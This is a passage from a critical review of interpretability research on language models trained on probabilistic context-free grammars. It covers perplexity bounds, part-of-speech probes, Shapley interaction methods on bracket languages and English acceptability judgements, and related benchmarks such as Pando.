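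To study the effect of training set size, Jumelet and Zuidema trained models on between 10,000 and 7.5 million sentences. The masked models levelled off at around 500,000 sentences. The causal models learned more slowly but kept improving and finished closer to their bound. However, these runs lasted at most 15,000 steps. At the stated batch size of 64, that covers only 960,000 sentences, about an eighth of the full corpus, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens beyond a million sentences. They also varied DeBERTa's depth from 1 to 20 layers. Larger models did better, so at least some of DeBERTa's shortfall comes from its size, but a considerable gap remained.

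### Problems with the bounds

As Jumelet and Zuidema say, their lower bounds are exact in the sense that the formulas are, but the numbers are less certain, especially for causal models. The program that computes prefix probabilities was so slow on this grammar that the causal results come from only 1,100 token probabilities. The difference between GPT-2 and OPT is probably too small to be meaningful with a sample of that size.

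The length limit is a bigger problem. The corpus contains only sentences of 6 to 25 tokens, so it doesn't follow the grammar's probabilities exactly, and a causal model can lower its perplexity by learning that no sentence ends early. Jumelet and Zuidema don't say how many of the sampled sentences fell outside these limits. If half did, each remaining sentence would be twice as probable in the corpus as in the grammar. With an average of 13 tokens per sentence, that would lower the best possible perplexity by about 5%, from 183 to roughly 174, and raise GPT-2's ratio to 1.11, the same as DeBERTa's. The finding that causal models come closer to the optimum therefore depends on how many sentences Jumelet and Zuidema discarded.

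The masked bound doesn't have this problem. A masked model's input includes all the other words, and therefore the length of the sentence, so the limit doesn't change which words are likely to fill the gap. But the masked calculation uses a shortcut from the parsing literature that may drop very improbable rules in long sentences. Jumelet and Zuidema expect this to make no noticeable difference but didn't check rigorously.

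### Watching word classes during training

The known probabilities also help us interpret a model's errors. If a model trained on ordinary text predicts nouns badly, we can't tell whether it hasn't learned enough about nouns or nouns are just hard to predict. When the text comes from the grammar, we can subtract the part of the model's error that no model could avoid.

Jumelet and Zuidema compared DeBERTa's word probabilities with the grammar's throughout training. They sorted the words into seven broad classes and averaged the difference between the two log probabilities within each class. Punctuation and pronouns were close to the true probabilities almost from the start, while other classes approached them at different stages. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that punctuation is easy because it depends more on position than on context, since most sentences end with a period. Overestimates and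 underestimates within a class can cancel out, so a small average difference doesn't guarantee that the individual predictions are good.

### The part-of-speech probe

Their other experiment used a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to test whether they encode some property. This probe predicted each word's part of speech from DeBERTa's activations. None of the test words appeared in its training set, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing that "table" is usually a noun. It reached about 90% accuracy. The information was present from about the third layer upwards, and the probe's performance stopped improving 40% of the way through training.

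They then compared the probability that the probe gave to the correct part of speech with three other quantities for the same word. The rank correlations were:

- 0.54 with the word's probability under the grammar
- 0.59 with its probability under DeBERTa
- −0.51 with the size of the difference between those two probabilities

The negative correlation means the probe did worse on words where DeBERTa deviated more from the grammar. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that representing part-of-speech information is "a prerequisite for competent language model performance".

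That goes beyond the evidence, because some words may be harder than others for both the probe and DeBERTa, without either difficulty causing the other. The 0.54 correlation supports this explanation. The grammar's probabilities don't depend on anything inside DeBERTa, so their correlation with the probe's success must come from properties of the words and their contexts. The same properties could produce the −0.51 correlation. One check would be to compare only words with similar probabilities under the grammar. A stronger test would be to remove the part-of-speech information from DeBERTa's activations and see whether its predictions get worse.

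The masked-word formula supports the conclusion better. The surrounding words affect its prediction only through the category weights, such as ¾ for a noun and ¼ for a verb, so a model that predicts perfectly must compute something equivalent to those weights. But the model need not store them in a form that a probe can read, and the argument is weaker for a model that is 11% above the bound.

It is also unclear how good 90% is. Some sentences are ambiguous, and Jumelet and Zuidema marked the probe against the one tree that had actually generated each sentence. A probe can't know more about that tree than the sentence reveals. The inside and outside probabilities tell us how much this is, because the probability of a category given the whole sentence is

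P(c | sentence) = α_c β_c(w) / Σ_k α_k β_k(w).

In the earlier example, suppose the word in the gap is "bark". The products are 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006 for a noun and 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0010 for a verb, which gives probabilities of 37.5% and 62.5%. The best possible probe would predict "verb" and be right 62.5% of the time. Averaging the highest probability over all words gives the best accuracy that any probe could reach. For broad parts of speech, one first adds up the probabilities of their subcategories. Jumelet and Zuidema didn't calculate this ceiling, although the masked bound uses the same α and β. A ceiling of 91% would mean that the probe did nearly as well as possible, while one of 99% would mean that either DeBERTa or the probe missed a good deal of the available information.

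Zhao and colleagues did make such a comparison. They trained RoBERTa models on text from a PCFG based on an English treebank and used probes to reconstruct each sentence's tree. A linear probe scored 71 out of 100 on their largest 12-head model, not far below the 82 scored by the inside-outside algorithm, which had full knowledge of the grammar. They also gave their probes a control task with random labels. A small neural network probe did slightly better than the linear probe on the real task but much better on the control task, so some of its success came from its own ability to learn.

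In their second paper, Jumelet and Zuidema didn't compare their probe with other interpretability methods, whereas their first paper ranked many methods against the same known answers. In his thesis, Jumelet leaves the use of interaction methods on the large grammar to future work. The second paper therefore provides a setting for testing interpretability methods, but it doesn't show which of them are faithful.

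### How Transformers handle such grammars

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, also trained GPT-2 models on artificial grammars, using ones whose strings run to hundreds of symbols and are hard to parse. They considered grammars based on English treebanks too easy because models with about 100,000 parameters could learn them well. Their probes recovered most of the grammar's categories from GPT-2's activations, but did worse on the largest phrases with DeBERTa. On the hardest grammar, probes identified the categories just below the root with 77.5% accuracy for DeBERTa, 85.9% for standard GPT-2, and about 94% for versions of GPT-2 that encode relative positions. Probes on an untrained GPT-2 reached 68.6%, so a raw probe score can be misleading.

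Allen-Zhu and Li also found that symbols at the end of a phrase attend strongly to the ends of neighboring phrases. This resembles dynamic programming, the standard way to parse, which combines solutions for short stretches into solutions for longer ones. But Wen and colleagues warned about this kind of evidence from attention patterns, and the resemblance doesn't establish that the model runs such an algorithm.

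Zhao and colleagues designed a Transformer that carries out the inside-outside algorithm. For their English grammar, the exact version needs about 1,600 attention heads per layer, compared with 12 in BERT. An approximate version needs only 15 heads and raises perplexity by 8.6%. DeBERTa's gap on Jumelet and Zuidema's grammar is similar, at 11%, so a small model could plausibly get that close to the bound with only a rough form of parsing.

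Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a Transformer of fixed depth can't recognize every context-free language. They prove that a Transformer can do so if it repeats some of its layers more times for longer inputs and has enough blank symbols for extra working space. These results concern strings of unlimited length, so they don't rule out learning sentences of at most 25 tokens.

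In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) propose that networks learn a grammar by starting with neighboring symbols. Pairs and triples that come from the same category have similar correlations with the label that the network must predict, so the network can group them, treat each group as a new symbol, and repeat this one level up. Parley and colleagues used this explanation to predict how the amount of training data needed grows with the number of rules, and experiments with convolutional networks and Transformers matched the prediction. However, their networks classified whole strings instead of predicting words, and their grammars had no recursive rules (rules that let a phrase contain another of the same kind).

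Schulz and colleagues trained small Transformers on simple grammars and found problems with deep recursion. During training, the error fell in all parts of a grammar at once, which is compatible with some word classes being learned sooner than others. When they tested a model with very low average loss on nested parentheses, its error grew as the nesting got deeper, even though the correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same in every test. Making the string longer without deeper nesting barely increased the error. Deeply nested strings are rare, so these errors hardly affect the average. GPT-2's ratio of 1.05 is also an average, so it could hide similar failures on the rarer constructions of the large grammar.

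## Whether the results carry over to English

A method that recovers the rules of a bracket language may still misdescribe a model of English. Jumelet and Zuidema regard this attribution generalisation problem as a key open question for all explanation methods. Their first paper ends with an experiment on real English sentences, where the methods that had done best on brackets no longer did best.

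### An experiment with acceptability judgements

Jumelet and Zuidema used a version of RoBERTa-base, a masked language model pretrained on ordinary English, that had been trained further on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). CoLA labels sentences as acceptable, or as unacceptable if they contain an error of syntax, word form or meaning. The task resembles telling well-formed strings from corrupted ones, but RoBERTa was far from perfect at it, with a Matthews correlation of 0.697 between its predictions and the labels (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

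No known grammar produced these sentences, so Jumelet and Zuidema used the *dependency parse* as the answer key instead. It links each word to its parent, the word it depends on grammatically. Only the root, usually the main verb, has no parent. In one of their example sentences, "I mixed the sugar into the butter", the root is "mixed", which is the parent of "I", "sugar" and "into". The parent of "butter" is "into", and the parent of each "the" is the noun after it.

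The parses came from spaCy, an automatic parser. ARR then measured how highly each word's interaction with its parent ranked among all of that word's interactions. Jumelet and Zuidema kept sentences of at most 14 words so that they could compute the Shapley indices exactly. They also dropped sentences with words that RoBERTa splits into pieces, which left about 60% of the validation set. They left out Archipelago because it puts each word in a single set, whereas several words can share a parent. They left out the plain Hessian because it required too much computation.

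ARR on English, with the Dyck-2 score in parentheses where there is one:

| Baseline | Group Ablation | SII | STII | IH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.702 (0.684) | 0.746 (0.555) | 0.741 (0.583) | 0.577 (0.591) |
| Padding token | 0.757 | 0.668 | 0.708 | 0.516 |
| Word frequencies | 0.518 (0.822) | 0.714 (0.876) | 0.704 (0.881) | – |
| Words sampled jointly | 0.491 (0.938) | 0.696 (0.923) | 0.658 (0.952) | – |

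The padding token is a filler symbol that makes sentences the same length. The last two baselines draw replacement words using statistics from 100,000 sentences in Google Books.

Nobody expected scores near 1 on English, so the order of the scores is more informative than their level. Group Ablation, SII and STII were each tested with three of the same baselines as in the Dyck-2 experiment, and for all three methods the order of those baselines is reversed. Joint sampling went from best on brackets to worst on English, and the zero baseline went from worst to best. A researcher who chose among these baselines using the bracket results would therefore have picked the worst of the three for English. Group Ablation with joint sampling fell furthest, from 0.938 to 0.491, which is no better than chance. One possible reason is that replacing almost any two words of an English sentence with random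 ones spoils it, so all pairs get similar scores.

The comparison omits swapped bracket types and the conditional baseline, the two best baselines for Dyck-2. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that future work could use a second masked language model to supply the conditional baseline's replacements. They take the zero baseline's high scores as a sign that zero is a better neutral value for RoBERTa. That inference assumes that dependency links are the right answer, which is also in doubt.

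### Two readings of the scores

Jumelet and Zuidema offer two explanations. Either the results on small languages don't predict how the methods behave on English, or they do, and the model uses dependency structure less than one might expect.

The experiment can't separate these because ARR depends on both the method and the model. If RoBERTa judged a sentence only by checking that the verb agrees with its subject, a faithful method would find a strong interaction between those two words and little between "the" and "sugar". Its ARR would be mediocre. An unfaithful method could get the same ARR on a model that used the whole parse. Perfect accuracy on brackets gave some assurance about the model, so a low score there was evidence against the method, but there is no such assurance for English.

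Even if the method is faithful and the model is competent, the parse may also be the wrong standard to compare the results against. As Jumelet and Zuidema point out, no single hierarchy captures everything in natural language, and words probably interact with words other than their parents. The two experiments also differ in the network, its training and its accuracy, so even if the first explanation is correct, we don't know which of these differences matters. Jumelet and Zuidema think it is too early to conclude that small artificial tasks can't be used to predict anything about larger ones.

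Jumelet and Zuidema also used Group Ablation with the padding token to check whether sentences with a higher ARR got more favorable acceptability predictions. The rank correlation was only 0.14, which they take as a sign that the extracted structure is only part of what drives the model's judgement. But parser errors alone could produce a correlation like this if the parser makes more mistakes on unacceptable sentences.

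Other research makes it unlikely that RoBERTa simply lacks syntactic knowledge. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 studies and concluded that Transformer language models encode a good deal of syntax. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the correct one of two nearly identical sentences, the median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement, and a larger RoBERTa was the strongest model with complete results. The second explanation is therefore more plausible if it means that the model knows the structure but doesn't rely on it for this task. There is less evidence about use, since only 19% of the studies involved intervening on a model to see whether its output changed, which Graichen and colleagues think is too few. Such an intervention on RoBERTa could help separate the two explanations. If removing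 dependency information ruined its acceptability judgements, a low ARR would be stronger evidence against the method.

### Grammar or closeness

The distance between words could explain the higher scores more simply. A word's parent is often right next to it, as in three of the six links in the sugar sentence. If nearby words interact more strongly whatever their grammatical relation, a method will rank parents highly without detecting any grammar. Jumelet and Zuidema don't report the score of a rule that ranks words by distance alone.

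We can work out the distance rule's score for the sugar sentence by ranking the other words by their closeness to each word, splitting ties evenly and putting the word itself last. The parent of "I" then ranks first out of six, while the parent of "into" ranks fifth. Averaged over the six links, this gives an ARR of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for random scores. Group Ablation with the padding token did better on this sentence, with 0.93. But Jumelet and Zuidema picked the sentence as an example of a high score, and the method's average over all sentences was 0.757. Without the distance rule's average over all sentences, we can't tell how much of that 0.757 reflects grammar.

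For the same method, ARR also tended to fall as sentences got longer (rank correlation −0.38). Jumelet and Zuidema find this unsurprising because a longer sentence has more words that could outrank the parent. However, ARR divides each rank by the number of other words, so having more words shouldn't lower it. Part of the effect may be arithmetic. If a word's own entry always comes last in its row, random scores give an average ARR of 0.63 in a five-word sentence and 0.54 in a fourteen-word one.

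Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, did control for distance. They estimated Shapley-Taylor interactions in GPT-2 and BERT on Wikipedia text, using the models' word predictions as the output. In both models, interactions weakened steadily as the two words got further apart and as the pair got further from the word to be predicted. They then compared only pairs matched on both distances, to test whether words separated by fewer dependency links interacted more.

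In GPT-2, syntactically closer word pairs interacted more, but only slightly. The statistically significant correlations between syntactic distance and interaction ran from −0.05 to −0.09. Singhvi and colleagues describe this as a strong correlation, but a value of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks. In BERT the significant correlations ran from −0.09 to 0.04, so in some groups the syntactically closer pairs interacted less. Because RoBERTa is also a masked model, the BERT result adds to the suspicion that much of RoBERTa's ARR is explained by words being close together in the sentence. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a model that judges acceptability may combine words differently from one that predicts them.

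The contrast between GPT-2 and BERT may not be stable either. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported that masked models tracked syntax more strongly than left-to-right models, the reverse of the published finding. The earlier version cut sentences off at 50 tokens and the published one at 20, but the cutoff shouldn't affect which kind of model uses grammar more.

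The published study's result on idioms is more encouraging. Singhvi and colleagues compared idioms such as "close call", whose words lose their usual meanings, with phrases such as "near miss", whose words often occur together but keep theirs. At equal distances, words in idioms interacted more than words in the other phrases, and both interacted more than average. This held in GPT-2 and BERT, so Shapley-Taylor scores on real language models reflect something besides position and how often words occur together.

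### How English-like the generated text is

Another way to narrow the gap is to make the artificial language more like English, as Jumelet and Zuidema did with the large grammar in their second paper. They compared that grammar's output with the treebank it came from and with the output of a simpler grammar, which they made by counting rules in the treebank without splitting categories.

In natural text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, which is called Zipf's law. Word frequencies in the generated text follow almost the same curve as in the treebank, though those of rare words are less erratic. Both grammars produce too many short sentences, but the split grammar is closer to the treebank. Jumelet and Zuidema could have selected sentences to correct this, but the corpus would then no longer have followed the grammar's probabilities. The split grammar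 is also closer to the treebank than the simpler grammar in how often sequences of two or more words occur, so splitting the categories preserved some information about which words go together.

The sentences themselves are less convincing. "Her mouth wasn't very close" could pass for English, but the same sample includes "Josh kept departing thirty hundred alibis no king."

Perplexity gives a rough measure of what the grammar lost. Models trained on the 500,000 treebank sentences reached perplexities of 41.1 (DeBERTa) and 115.0 (GPT-2). Models trained on the generated text had higher perplexities, 71.1 and 192.8, despite having 15 times as many training sentences. More training on the generated text could not close this gap, because even the grammar's own predictions score 63.9 and 183.1. Real sentences contain clues to the next word that the generated ones lack. Jumelet and Zuidema didn't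 identify these clues but suggest that BLiMP could help identify them.

The loss of meaning may also change how the models work inside. Earlier researchers found that BERT's upper layers seem to represent parts of speech less and the meaning of the sentence more. In the DeBERTa model trained on generated text, however, the part-of-speech probe did as well in the upper layers as in the lower ones. Jumelet and Zuidema attribute this to the training data, where attending to syntax helps the model more than it does in real text. An interpretability method that passes a test on such a model has therefore been tested on a model with less meaning to represent than one trained on real text.

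Still, this grammar is far closer to English than brackets are. Besides running the interaction methods on models trained on it, Jumelet proposes varying the grammar's complexity to see how the faithfulness of explanations changes as the models fit the grammar less well. This would add intermediate steps between brackets and CoLA, and might show where the ranking of the baselines starts to change.

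The grammar would also help with the choice of baseline, because a PCFG exactly defines the probabilities that the conditional baseline needs, which nobody knows for English. Computing them for 2.5 million rules would be slow, though. Exact Shapley indices would take too much computation for the longest sentences, but Singhvi and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling. The researcher would also have to decide which pairs of words count as linked, because the grammar produces nested phrases instead of matched partners.

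### Methods that look inside the network

In his thesis, Jumelet writes that the decision to study feature interactions "may have been suboptimal". When the project began in 2021, attribution methods dominated the field, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network through its internal parts, was just beginning. He still sees value in attribution but suggests that methods tied to a model's components may be more faithful.

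A recent benchmark, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), gives reason to doubt this. The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, to follow known rules. Each copy learned to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, by applying a decision tree that used one to four of ten labeled facts. Another language model then received ten of a copy's answers and the output of one interpretability method, and had to predict the copy's other answers.

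When the copies had no training in explaining themselves, the predictions were 75.0% correct without any interpretability method. Two attribution methods based on gradients raised this to 77.9% and 79.7%. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into simpler features, gave 74.9%. Circuit tracing, which follows the influence of such features through the network, gave 73.3%. Zhong and colleagues also checked the methods' scores directly, without the second language model. The gradient scores distinguished the facts in the rule from the others fairly well, while the sparse autoencoder scores did no better than chance.

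This is evidence against current component-based methods, though on a narrow task. The researchers used existing sparse autoencoders, which were not made for the altered copies, and real behavior rarely follows a small decision tree over labeled facts. They didn't test interaction methods, but their hardest cases suggest a use for such methods. With four relevant facts, the better gradient method greatly improved identification of those facts but raised prediction accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Zhong and colleagues attribute the small gain to the difficulty of recovering exact numerical thresholds. Separate scores for each fact also don't show how the facts combine.

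Even within a single network, a result found on one kind of input can fail to carry over to another. Li and colleagues studied small Transformers that had learned either to count brackets or to check their nesting. They disabled the attention patterns by making every position attend equally to all earlier ones. This reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.6% on familiar kinds of string but had large effects on the unfamiliar kind, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

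Those patterns were still informative. Networks in which some attention heads tracked nesting errors on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. One type of head predicted that a network would follow the rule, even though networks with that type followed it better when their attention was disabled. Li and colleagues found a similar link in 79 models that turned English statements into questions. They propose judging an interpretation by whether it predicts a model's behavior on new kinds of input, even if it isn't faithful to the mechanism. Unlike ARR, this standard doesn't require a list of the correct interactions, so researchers could apply it to models of ordinary English. But it measures something different from what Jumelet and Zuidema measured, since an explanation can predict what a model will do without showing how.
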